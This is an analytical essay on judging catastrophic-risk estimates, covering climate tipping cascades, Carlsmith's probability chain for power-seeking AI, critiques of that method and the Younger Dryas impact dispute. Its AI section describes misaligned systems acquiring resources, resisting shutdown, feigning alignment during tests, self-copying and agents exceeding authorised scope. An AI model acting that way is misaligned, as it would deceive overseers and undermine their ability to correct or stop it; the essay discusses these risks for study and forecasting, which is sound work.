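Wunderling, Donges and colleagues (2021), in *Interacting tipping elements increase risk of climate domino effects under global warming*, simulated the two ice sheets, the Atlantic circulation and the Amazon as a network. They took the links from the 2005 and 2006 judgements of Kriegler's experts, and knew of no comparable survey since.

Each element has a state x, which is −1 today and about +1 after tipping. For an element with one neighbour in state y,

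rate of change of x = [−x³ + x + c + ½d(y + 1)] / τ

Here c is the pressure from global warming, d is the strength of the link and τ sets how slowly the element responds. Without the neighbour, the element tips when c passes 0.385. While the neighbour is in its present state, y + 1 is zero and the link has no effect. Once the neighbour has tipped, the link adds about d to the pressure. If c grows in proportion to warming and an element would tip by itself at 2 °C, a link of strength 0.1 to a tipped neighbour supplies about a quarter of the pressure needed and lowers the threshold to about 1.5 °C. A link stronger than 0.385 would tip the element without any warming.

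A negative d protects an element. Meltwater from Greenland weakens the Atlantic circulation, but a weaker circulation cools Greenland. An earlier study had found that this loop might stabilise the climate. Wunderling and colleagues varied the thresholds, the link strengths and the uncertain directions over very many runs. On balance, the links destabilised the network. Cascades most often started with the ice sheets and were most often passed on by the Atlantic circulation.

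Global temperature is an input to this model, so an element that tips cannot raise it. The simulations therefore explore the direct effects in the fourth link of the Hothouse Earth chain, but not the extra warming in the third or the self-sustaining rise in the fifth. The team call their approach a "hypotheses generator" for more detailed models. The journal's notice (Earth System Dynamics, 2021) was less restrained, describing the risk of cascades as "enormous". Ricarda Winkelmann, one of the team, called the analysis conservative in the Potsdam Institute's *Tipping elements can destabilize each other, leading to climate domino effects* (2021), because it leaves out several elements and interactions. However, some of the missing interactions could be stabilising.

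The word "cascade" covers several different sequences. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025), a review of methods, describes three proposed by Klose and colleagues. In a domino cascade, the tipping of one element is enough to tip the next one. In a two-phase cascade, it brings the next element closer to tipping, but that element tips only after further warming. In a joint cascade, both tip at nearly the same time. Halting the warming could interrupt a two-phase cascade but not a domino cascade, so anyone making a claim about cascades ought to specify which kind they mean.

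Percentages from such models also need careful interpretation. In *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks*, a later study of the same four elements, "tipping risk" is the share of runs in which at least one element tips, across 11,000 combinations of settings for each temperature path. That share is a probability only if the spread of settings matches what people believe about them. For Greenland, Wunderling and colleagues cite a threshold between 0.8 and 3.2 °C. If every value in that range is equally likely, the chance that the threshold lies below 1.5 °C is 29 percent. If the probability instead peaks in the middle and falls linearly to zero at both ends, the chance is 17 percent. *Towards the incorporation of tipping elements in global climate risk management* gives a 24.8 percent chance of crossing Greenland's threshold this century under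 a 1.5 °C goal, and warns that the figure largely depends on the assumed distribution.

### The catalogue of 2022 and its successors

A reassessment led by Armstrong McKay (2022) raised the number of tipping elements from nine in 2008 to 16, nine of them important for the whole planet and seven for their regions. According to Carbon Brief's *Global warming above 1.5C could trigger ‘multiple’ tipping points*, the new definition requires that change sustain itself once the threshold has passed, but not that it be fast. El Niño, one of the five systems in the 2009 elicitation, is not on the list because other researchers had argued that it has no tipping point.

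| Element | Threshold range in the 2021 network | Threshold in the 2022 catalogue | Years to complete the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | 0.8–3.2 °C | 1.5 °C (0.8–3.0) | 1,000–15,000 |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 0.8–5.5 °C | 1.5 °C (1.0–3.0) | 500–13,000 |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 3.5–6.0 °C | 4.0 °C (1.4–8.0) | 15–300 |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5–4.5 °C | 3.5 °C (2.0–6.0) | 50–200 |

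The range for West Antarctica narrowed while those for the Atlantic and the Amazon widened considerably, so some of the thresholds in the 2021 network were too precise. The timescales in the last column also imply that most of the simulated cascades would be slow, because they start with the ice sheets, which take at least centuries to collapse. The catalogue estimates that a collapse of the Atlantic circulation would cool the world by about 0.5 °C on average, which would work against the warming that the Hothouse Earth scenario requires.

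Science Reporter's *Risk of Passing Multiple Climate Tipping Points Escalates above 1.5°C Global Warming* lists five of the 16 elements that might already tip at 2022 temperatures: the two ice sheets, abrupt permafrost thaw, convection in the Labrador Sea and tropical coral reefs. At 1.5 °C of warming, tipping becomes likely for four of these and possible for five others.

The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, by about 160 scientists, went further and said that warm-water coral reefs had passed their tipping point. It put the threshold at 1.2 °C of warming, and the world had already warmed by about 1.4 °C. This level of warming was still below the catalogue's central value of 1.5 °C for the threshold. Some reef specialists agreed that reefs were in steep decline but thought corals might adapt enough for some to survive 2 °C.

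A different 2025 study, by Jakob Deutloff, Hermann Held and Timothy Lenton, comes closer to testing Hothouse Earth. They estimated that, on an emissions path close to current policies, the catalogue's elements have an average 62 percent probability of tipping. Adding the warming from carbon released by thawing permafrost and Amazon dieback raised the probabilities only modestly. This supports the second link, from warming to tipping, much more than the idea that tipping then causes further tipping through the carbon cycle. However, the 62 percent figure depends on the catalogue's temperature thresholds, and van Westen's 2026 simulations cast doubt on using any single temperature for the Atlantic collapse, because the collapse depended on the pace of warming.

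Nobody has yet repeated the elicitation of 2005 and 2006 on the same scale. In the Potsdam Institute's announcement of the catalogue (2022), Armstrong McKay called for deeper analysis of the interactions and said a model intercomparison was starting. The intercomparison would help make the field less dependent on a few people. Schellnhuber co-wrote the elicitation and the Hothouse Earth paper, and Donges and Winkelmann co-wrote the Hothouse Earth paper and the network study.

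### Confidence and likelihood

The IPCC reports judgement on two scales. Likelihood is the probability of an outcome and runs from "exceptionally unlikely" (below 1 percent) and "very unlikely" (below 10 percent) up to "very likely" (above 90 percent) and "virtually certain" (above 99 percent). Confidence runs from "very low" to "very high" and reflects the quality and agreement of the evidence behind a statement. High confidence doesn't require high likelihood. For example, one can have very high confidence that a fair coin is about as likely as not to land heads.

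In its 2019 report on the oceans, the panel called a collapse of the Atlantic circulation this century "very unlikely" with "medium confidence", meaning that it judged the probability to be low on evidence of middling strength. The 2021 assessment kept only the medium confidence, which a reader might mistake for a roughly even chance of collapse.

The panel's phrase "low-likelihood, high-impact" causes further confusion. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) point out in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* that the panel also uses it for outcomes whose probability nobody knows well, such as the rapid loss of ice sheets. They propose "unknown-likelihood" for these. The change would be worth making, since a planner can reasonably give less weight to a danger known to be improbable, but not merely because its probability is unknown.

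The intervals in Kriegler's survey handle this more neatly. An expert who answers 0.05 to 0.9 is giving a probability and also showing how little evidence supports it, and the answer can still be used in calculations.

### The quarrel over "tipping points"

Kopp and colleagues object to grouping these processes under the single name "tipping points". People expect a tipping point to be abrupt, irreversible and self-amplifying, but not all of these processes have all three properties. The loss of an ice sheet is irreversible and self-amplifying, but it is not abrupt on a human timescale. Arctic summer sea ice, which many reviews still list as a tipping point, shrinks in proportion to warming and would recover if the world cooled. The term is now also applied to electric cars, food waste and social cohesion.

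They also question whether a threshold always exists. When chance determines whether the Atlantic circulation collapses in a simulation, the system may have two stable states, but no level of forcing separates the two outcomes.

Kopp's team also object to the term "tipping point" on political grounds. Hansen, Lenton and others took it up in the 2000s partly to create urgency. Kopp's team answer that people act on threats that seem certain and close, and that floods and heatwaves do more to open the way to new policy than a distant ice sheet can. They fear that scientists will lose credibility if the public comes to believe in a "1.5 °C tipping point" and then sees nothing special happen at that temperature.

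Lenton told Grist that the paper misrepresented his group's efforts to clarify the term, and that readers "could get the false impression" that tipping points don't exist. In his experience, the phrase helps people understand the risk. He was also sad to see climate researchers arguing with each other while facing organised opposition.

Both sides have a point about definitions. The 2022 catalogue dropped Arctic summer sea ice and stopped requiring change to be fast, which answers part of the complaint. But writers still stretch the idea, as when *Diagnosing earth's tipping points* compares tipping elements to the planet's "vital organs". The comparison suggests that the whole planet fails if one element does, which is the disputed claim about cascades.

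There is little evidence that the phrase "tipping points" motivates or discourages people. Kopp's team cite an experiment, *Tipping points ahead?*, in which some participants read about gradual climate change and others about tipping points. The two groups did not differ significantly in how controllable they thought climate change was or in how much they believed action could achieve. Respondents to a British survey, *Public perceptions of climate tipping points*, rated Hothouse Earth as one of the less likely outcomes and one of the most serious. The fears Kopp's team raise about fatalism and lost credibility are still hypotheses to test, and the team present them that way.

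### Climate Endgame and the neglected worst case

In *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), eleven researchers argued that science neglects the worst outcomes of climate change, including societal collapse and human extinction. They cited counts of words in IPCC reports, in which warming of 3 °C or more appeared less often than its probability would justify. They wanted research on mass deaths, on how famine, conflict and financial crises might trigger one another, and on how climate change might combine with other global dangers. One of their examples was that two billion people might live in extreme heat by 2070. Five of the eleven had also worked on the Hothouse Earth paper.

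Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied that the literature was already full of extreme scenarios. Thousands of papers use a very high emissions pathway that now looks implausible, and the estimate of two billion people in extreme heat also assumes high emissions. They added that exaggerated fears do harm, citing the coercive birth control that followed the overpopulation forecasts of the 1960s and 1970s.

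Kemp's group answered that studying high emissions is different from studying catastrophe. Most papers that use the extreme pathway estimate something like crop yields or river flow, and few cover what would happen if several such losses occurred together. Warming could also be high without high emissions if the climate is more sensitive than expected. The IPCC's 2021 assessment put the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide at 3 °C, very likely between 2 and 5 °C. By proportion, emissions that would most likely cause 2.7 °C of long-term warming could cause 4.5 °C if sensitivity is at the top of that range.

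Burgess and colleagues are right that a worst case loses much of its value when its emissions are implausible, and a study of catastrophe should state how likely its starting point is. But their reply doesn't fill the gap that Kemp's group identified. Researchers have studied the physics far more than the last step, from climate damage to the failure of societies, just as they once studied the physics of nuclear winter far more than the step from cooling to famine.

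### Do scientists err towards understatement?

All of these methods rely on expert judgement, which might be biased in one direction. Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes, Jessica O'Reilly and Michael Oppenheimer argued in 2013 that climate scientists tend towards understatement, which they called "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint and scepticism, and they lose more standing for predicting a disaster that doesn't happen than for failing to predict one that does.

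Sea level was among their main examples. In 2007 the IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 cm by the end of the century, but left out any future acceleration in ice-sheet flow because models could not yet represent it. Satellites measured a rise of about 3.2 mm a year between 1993 and 2011, while the panel's central projections were about 2 mm a year.

Temperature forecasts don't show the same lean. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed. Ten matched it, and 14 did once the team allowed for differences between assumed and actual emissions. Errors in the other direction are also easy to find. The IPCC wrote in 2007 that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035, and later withdrew the claim. Later models also gave milder forecasts of nuclear winter and Antarctic cliff collapse than the first ones did.

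Most of these overstatements came from single teams, however, and Brysse and colleagues were writing chiefly about assessments, in which many authors must agree on a text. If a panel can agree only on the processes its models represent, it will leave out the others, and for ice sheets the missing processes mostly speed up the loss. Brysse and colleagues' thesis is fairly convincing for such panels but weak as a rule about scientists in general. It doesn't justify adding a margin to every published figure, because the direction of the error depends on what the models omit.

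Oppenheimer also co-wrote the paper against the term "tipping points", and both he and Kopp worked with Bamber on the sea-level elicitation. They evidently thought they could take the worst outcomes seriously while objecting to the most popular name for them.

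## Putting a probability on the chain: power-seeking AI

Kriegler's experts gave probabilities for separate events, such as the loss of an ice sheet, and the team combined them afterwards. For a single chain, a forecaster can multiply the conditional probabilities of its links. Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, did this for the claim that advanced AI systems will seek power and disempower humanity. His report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), first became public in April 2021. Other people later gave their own numbers for the same links, and comparing these shows where they disagreed and how the multiplication can mislead.

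### Six premises

The argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power today, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans to achieve objectives. They model the world accurately enough to predict what they could gain from power over people.

Power helps with almost any objective, so an AI system whose objectives differ from what people intended might try to acquire money, computers or influence, and to stop anyone from switching it off. Carlsmith calls this misaligned power-seeking. The system doesn't need to be conscious or hate humans to behave this way.

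| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's estimate in 2021, given the premises above it | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility: people can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in misaligned ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
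| High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power in ways that together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: the loss of power drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

The possibility estimate was Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress. For the incentives estimate, he expected many tasks to require planning and an understanding of the wider world, but gave a 20 percent chance that collections of specialised systems would do those tasks instead.

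Carlsmith found the difficulty of alignment much harder to judge. Developers select systems that behave well when measured, but they don't directly control or understand the systems' objectives. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it actually meets, and strong selection against visible power-seeking might achieve much of that. A system could also pass its tests by pretending to be better aligned than it is. Carlsmith thought this possible but dependent on fairly specific conditions, because the system would have to care about being deployed and its deception would have to go undetected.

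If alignment proved difficult, he expected less careful developers to deploy such systems anyway and others to follow. But he also expected smaller failures to give some warning first. And $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from disempowering humanity.

Carlsmith said these numbers should be "held very lightly". Low and high values for the premises gave totals from about 1 to 40 percent. He also called his estimate a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises were false. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. His note gave only the new total, so readers can't tell which premises he had reassessed.

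### How far the reviewers disagreed

Twelve reviewers gave totals from 0.00002 percent to more than 77 percent, with a median of about 3 percent. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, then put the same premises to its superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. Carlsmith published their figures, last updated in May 2023, in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

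| | Possibility | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
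| Superforecasters (medians) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |

Aschenbrenner gave the same probabilities as Carlsmith for three of the six premises. His probabilities for the other three were lower by factors of about 2.6, 2 and 1.9, which multiply to a factor of about ten. The two could differ this much overall without either finding the other's view of any single premise absurd.

Very low totals also need an allowance for the chance that the argument itself is wrong. This allowance would barely change Carlsmith's 5 percent, but it could easily be larger than Thorstad's one in five million.

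Two of the stated totals differ from the product of the probabilities in their row. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44 percent, but his overall estimate was 65 percent. He also worried that the method is misleading. The superforecasters' medians multiply to about 0.2 percent, a fifth of their direct estimate. Part of that gap may be an artefact, because multiplying the median for each step need not give the same result as multiplying each person's figures and then taking the median.

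### When premises depend on each other

Suppose a forecaster puts each of six premises at 60 percent. If the premises are independent, the chain has a probability of 0.6⁶, or 4.7 percent.

Now suppose that they share a common cause. There is an even chance that every premise has a probability of 90 percent and an even chance that every premise has a probability of 30 percent. Taken alone, each premise still has a probability of 60 percent, the average of the two. But the probability of the chain is

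½ × 0.9⁶ + ½ × 0.3⁶ = 0.27

The result is nearly six times as high because each premise that holds is evidence that the forecaster is in the 90 percent case.

| Premise | Chance of being in the 90% case, given that the earlier premises held | Probability that this premise holds | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 45% |
| 3 | 90% | 84% | 38% |
| 4 | 96% | 88% | 33% |
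| 5 | 99% | 89% | 30% |
| 6 | 99.6% | 90% | 27% |

Multiplying the third column gives the right answer. It would be a mistake to keep using 60 percent after assuming that the earlier premises held. Carlsmith asked for conditional probabilities for this reason, but acknowledged that people may struggle to imagine learning that a premise is true and to adjust their estimates far enough.

In the AI chain, one common cause might be the general carelessness of developers and governments. If they are careless enough to deploy systems that do $1 trillion of damage, they are probably less able to stop the damage from growing. Dependence can also lower the product. A trillion-dollar failure might frighten governments into banning whole classes of AI systems, which would make disempowerment less likely than it seemed beforehand.

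The probability of a catastrophe also depends on how many separate routes lead to it. If three independent routes each have a 5 percent probability of causing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent. Someone who examined only one route would underestimate the total risk at 5 percent.

Dependence between routes lowers this figure, as it does for tipping events. If all three routes require the same breakthrough, which has a 10 percent probability, and each then has an independent 50 percent chance of leading to catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8.75 percent.

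*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns about lists of possible routes to catastrophe for a similar reason. An imaginative writer can usually think of ten routes, and if each is given a 5 percent probability and treated as independent, the chance that at least one occurs is about 40 percent.

### Does splitting a claim bias the answer?

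The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to the whole method and calls it the "multiple-stage fallacy". Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at best an even chance at each, and arrived at a 2 percent chance overall. By late March Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at 75 percent.

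According to Arbital, several errors push the product down. Forecasters don't update enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have occurred. They also overlook ways to bypass a stage. Trump, for example, won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the party convention, which had been Silver's last stage. People also avoid extreme probabilities, so adding stages lowers the product whatever the subject. Someone who never goes above 80 percent for any stage can't put a chain of ten stages above 11 percent, and a motivated sceptic can always lower the figure further by adding stages.

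Yudkowsky's advice never to use the method goes further than the example justifies. An event with a 2 percent chance sometimes happens, and Arbital accepts that a low forecast may have been reasonable in 2015. The gap between 25 and 75 percent is better evidence of a mistake, but the mistake is in the numbers Silver supplied, because the rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is exact.

Carlsmith adds that a forecaster who skips the intermediate steps can overlook how many things have to happen. He tried a version with only three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. This is a weak check, as he admitted, because he was used to the six-premise version and had made his answers agree.

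The opposite complaint is that a long story feels more likely than it is. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in the following year. A second group judged the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break, and gave a higher probability. But the combination cannot be more likely than the break alone, since every case with both is also a case with a break. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the story easier to believe.

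Carlsmith felt some of this doubt about his own argument, which struck him as "a very specific way things could go". He suspected that such detailed visions of the future are generally wrong. He also noted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for weak assumptions in the academic literature on existential risk from AI. They searched two databases of scholarly journals in September 2024 and found 233 entries. Removing duplicates and papers that did not fit their criteria left 81 peer-reviewed papers, and at least two of the three researchers read each one. They found "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims", including speculative calculations of tipping points, and little attention to infrastructure, institutions or politics. Some papers linked the danger to machines becoming conscious, and one predicted that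 AI would develop motives once it became aware of its own mortality.

They also cite the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, who complains that writers drop the "if", so that a conditional possibility starts to look like a present problem. Assigning a probability to each link guards against this because it keeps every condition visible.

The review is good evidence that peer review has not filtered out weak arguments in this field. Its conclusion applies less directly to Carlsmith's argument, which depends on what a system can do and how it plans. The review also covers only journal literature, whereas much of the debate has taken place in reports, books and blog posts. An "unsubstantiated" claim is one that lacks support, which justifies wide uncertainty but not, by itself, a probability near zero.

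### Counting the ways to survive

Two of Carlsmith's reviewers thought his premises framed the question misleadingly. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland argues that asking how to avoid a catastrophe may bias risk estimates downwards, because the real aim is to reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. Nate Soares similarly treated survival as the outcome that needs many things to go right.

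The estimate can change greatly depending on whether a forecaster lists the requirements for catastrophe or for survival. If catastrophe has six requirements and the forecaster gives each 80 percent, the chance of catastrophe is 26 percent. If the six requirements are for survival instead, the same answers put the chance of catastrophe at 74 percent. A forecaster who is inclined to say "80 percent" to everything therefore determines the result by choosing the list. People have to decide which outcome needs more things to go right from the facts, because the arithmetic doesn't show it.

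*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, lists four ways humanity might survive, any one of which is enough. Humanity might survive because science never produces extremely powerful AI (a technical plateau), because governments ban it (a cultural plateau), because the goals of powerful systems keep them from destroying us (alignment), or because people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems (oversight). The probability of destruction is therefore the probability that all four fail, with each failure estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed.

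| Imagined forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Puts most hope in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Puts most hope in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

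The pessimist's probability of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their probabilities for each survival story differ only ninefold. Cappelen and colleagues also consider a hesitant pessimist who gives each story a 5 to 25 percent chance. They put this pessimist's probability of destruction between 24 and 81 percent, but the lower end should be 32 percent (0.75⁴).

They think the strong optimist is overconfident and that a risk of at least 5 percent is hard to avoid. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that at least one of the plateaus happens. The total risk is then below 5 percent only if alignment or oversight has a more than 75 percent chance of succeeding when neither plateau happens. Their figure can't be compared directly with Carlsmith's, because they consider the next few thousand years rather than the period to 2070, and they count misuse by people as well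 as misaligned AI.

This method has the same logical form as Carlsmith's chain, in which humanity also escapes if any one premise fails. It is open to the same bias. For example, adding a fifth survival story at 50 percent would halve the moderate optimist's risk to about 3 percent. Its advantage is that sceptics who use it have to say what will protect humanity, whereas a critic of Carlsmith's chain can simply call it speculative.

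Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that people would have many chances to intervene before AI caused their extinction. One species usually drives another extinct by competing for resources, hunting it or changing its environment. AI depends on people for its power, chips and data centres. It could do without people only if mining, shipping, manufacturing and construction were all automated, which would take a long time and be easy to see. Giving AI control of weapons of mass destruction would be another visible step. Richards and colleagues consider extinction by AI possible but extremely unlikely, and think it should not be a global priority.

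The argument works best against a sudden disaster caused by a system with no control over the physical world. It is weaker if checkpoints fail together. Suppose there are five checkpoints and people miss each one 20 percent of the time. If the misses are independent, people miss all five about 0.03 percent of the time. But suppose there is a 10 percent chance of competition so fierce that people miss each checkpoint 90 percent of the time, and that otherwise they miss each one about 12 percent of the time. The average miss rate for a single checkpoint is still about 20 percent, but the chance of missing all five rises to about 6 percent.

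Carlsmith had considered much the same defence, which he called corrective feedback. He noted that accidents had reduced the use of nuclear power and that societies had refrained from cloning humans. He thought correction might well avert a catastrophe, but saw several ways it could fail. Capabilities might rise too fast, for example if AI systems automated AI research. Safer systems might cost more or do less, leaving careful developers behind their competitors. Misaligned systems might behave well for a long time after deployment, until seeking power was worth the risk of detection.

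In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) restate three arguments, including the checkpoints argument, as explicit premises and a conclusion. They say such arguments appear mostly in the media and have received little academic scrutiny, and they don't claim that any particular critic would accept the whole reconstruction. In their outline of the case for existential risk, a misaligned system would resist correction and a superintelligent one could anticipate correction. Defenders of checkpoints therefore have to show that people would notice each checkpoint and would be willing and still able to act.

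Richards and colleagues also fear that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues examine a related argument and find no evidence for its premise that such talk has caused the hype and investment around AI.

### Two months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, tested whether discussion would bring two opposed groups closer together. It used an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in 2024, describes eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls in April and May 2023.

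The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists in the subject. The 11 concerned participants were all specialists. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and the wider effective altruism community recommended them. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
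| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

In the first two rows, a catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, which is stricter than Carlsmith's disempowerment. Estimates moved only slightly, and argument did not account for all of the movement. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to new attention to AI risk from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap between their estimates.

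The final estimates differ by a factor of about 170. If each group had used a chain of six premises, with the disagreement spread evenly across them, the concerned would have put every premise at about 76 percent and the sceptics at about 33 percent. Neither group was asked for such a chain, but the calculation shows that ordinary disagreements about each premise could produce a gap this large.

The participants also searched for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Based on the participants' forecasts, learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

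The institute gives an example of an informative question for a forecaster who puts the risk at 25 percent. The answer has a 20 percent chance of lowering that estimate to 6.2 percent, and would otherwise raise it to 29.7 percent. The two results average 25 percent when weighted by their chances, as they must if the forecaster is consistent. A question can therefore be very informative to one person without being expected to bring two people's estimates much closer together.

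These groups were small and chosen because they disagreed, so their medians don't represent experts in general. The lack of change in their estimates is still informative, because the participants had far more time than most people who argue about AI. Carlsmith reacted similarly to the superforecasters' reviews of his report. Few of their arguments persuaded him, he was unsure how far to trust their record on long-range questions, and he already knew that many thoughtful people gave lower estimates. He did become somewhat more sceptical of his own view.

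The sceptics tended to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps and said that demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would persuade them more.

### What recent evidence bears on

Progress in 2025 and 2026 bears most directly on the premises about possibility and incentives. AI systems can now carry out much longer tasks without help, and companies use them as agents that plan and act. Carlsmith's original estimates of 65 percent for possibility and 80 percent for incentives therefore look low, though agents that write software well may not outperform the best humans at strategy or persuasion.

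Developers have also reported AI agents acting outside their authorised scope. These incidents are relevant to alignment difficulty and show the behaviour in the high-impact premise on a small scale, with damage far below $1 trillion. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adds a useful precondition, situational awareness, which means that a system can tell that it is an AI and whether it is in training or deployment. Evidence of situational awareness would make good behaviour in tests less reassuring, because a system could behave differently once deployed.

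Disempowerment is the hardest premise to test in advance. Regulation and how quickly companies correct failures are indirect evidence, but coping with small failures may not show that people could cope with large ones. The catastrophe premise is partly a question of values, as Carlsmith remarked about the superforecasters' 40 percent estimate, and forecasting skill may not help much with it.

If possibility and incentives were both certain, Carlsmith's original total would rise only from 5 to about 10 percent. The superforecasters were more confident than he was about possibility, incentives and alignment difficulty, yet their total was a fifth of his. Further progress in AI capabilities will therefore settle little of this disagreement unless it also shows whether people can detect and stop misaligned power-seeking.

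## Judging a dispute that stays open: the Younger Dryas impact and mirror life

Eight weeks of discussion barely changed either group's estimate of AI risk, and other disputes about catastrophe have stayed open for decades. Readers still have to decide how far to believe such claims, and governments may have to act before anyone settles them. Researchers can take as long as they need to work out whether a comet set off a cold spell 12,900 years ago, because hardly any decision depends on the answer. "Mirror" bacteria, which nobody has yet made, are different because it might take a disaster to settle whether they are dangerous.

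### The comet and the black layer

The Younger Dryas was a sudden return to near-glacial cold that interrupted the warming at the end of the last ice age and lasted about 1,200 years. Most researchers attribute it to a weakening of the Atlantic overturning circulation. The traditional explanation for that weakening is a flood of meltwater from a lake beside the North American ice sheet, but after decades of work nobody has established where the water came from or which way it flowed.

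In *Evidence for an extraterrestrial impact 12,900 years ago*, Firestone and colleagues (2007) proposed a different trigger. At about 50 sites in North America, a black, carbon-rich layer dates from roughly the start of the cooling. Bones of extinct large mammals and tools of the Clovis people, early inhabitants of the continent, lie below this layer but not in it or above it. The team also reported materials they interpreted as debris from space. According to a summary by Boslough (2012), a critic, they proposed that one or more loosely built objects exploded over the ice sheet, the shock wave destabilised the ice, and the climate cooled. In their account, heat from the explosions also started widespread fires, and the large mammals and the Clovis culture disappeared.

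Two years later the proponents reported that sediments of the same age contained abundant nanodiamonds, microscopic diamonds that an impact might produce. The climate scientists at RealClimate (2009) remained sceptical and complained that reporters had overlooked how much more work such a large idea would need.

Other teams then tried to repeat the findings. In 2009 Todd Surovell and colleagues looked for the magnetic grains and spherules at seven sites, two of which Firestone's team had studied, and could not reproduce any of the results. In 2010 Tyrone Daulton and colleagues found no nanodiamonds in the material they examined and suggested that the proponents had mistaken another form of carbon for diamond. A year later Nicholas Pinter and colleagues published a "requiem" for the hypothesis. They reported that seven of its 12 original lines of evidence had failed replication and attributed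 the rest to ordinary processes.

The dispute continued after the requiem was published. In 2012 Malcolm LeCompte and colleagues examined three of Surovell's sites without knowing which samples came from the critical layer. They found abundant spherules in that layer at all three sites and argued that Surovell's team had departed from the original procedure. In *Very high-temperature impact melt products as evidence for cosmic airbursts and impacts*, Bunch, Hermes and colleagues added melted glass to the list of markers.

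The critics then challenged the dating. In 2014 David Meltzer and colleagues reviewed 29 sites and accepted only three as securely dated to the start of the cooling. The proponents replied in 2015 with a statistical model of 354 dates from 23 sites, which placed the layer within a single century. In 2020 Ian Jorgeson and colleagues simulated the radiocarbon dates that one event would produce at many sites, and found the real dates too scattered to match.

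### Platinum in the ice

The most interesting evidence came from outside the group of proponents. In 2013 Michail Petaev and colleagues tested the hypothesis on ice from central Greenland and found a spike of platinum near the start of the Younger Dryas. It averaged about 30 parts per trillion over some 21 years and peaked at about 80. They found no comparable rise in iridium, the metal from which Alvarez's team had inferred an asteroid. Petaev's team suggested an unusual iron meteorite, poor in iridium, but could not identify the source. They also noted that such an object was unlikely to explode in the air or start the proposed fires, so the platinum was better evidence for an impact of some kind than for the one the proponents had described.

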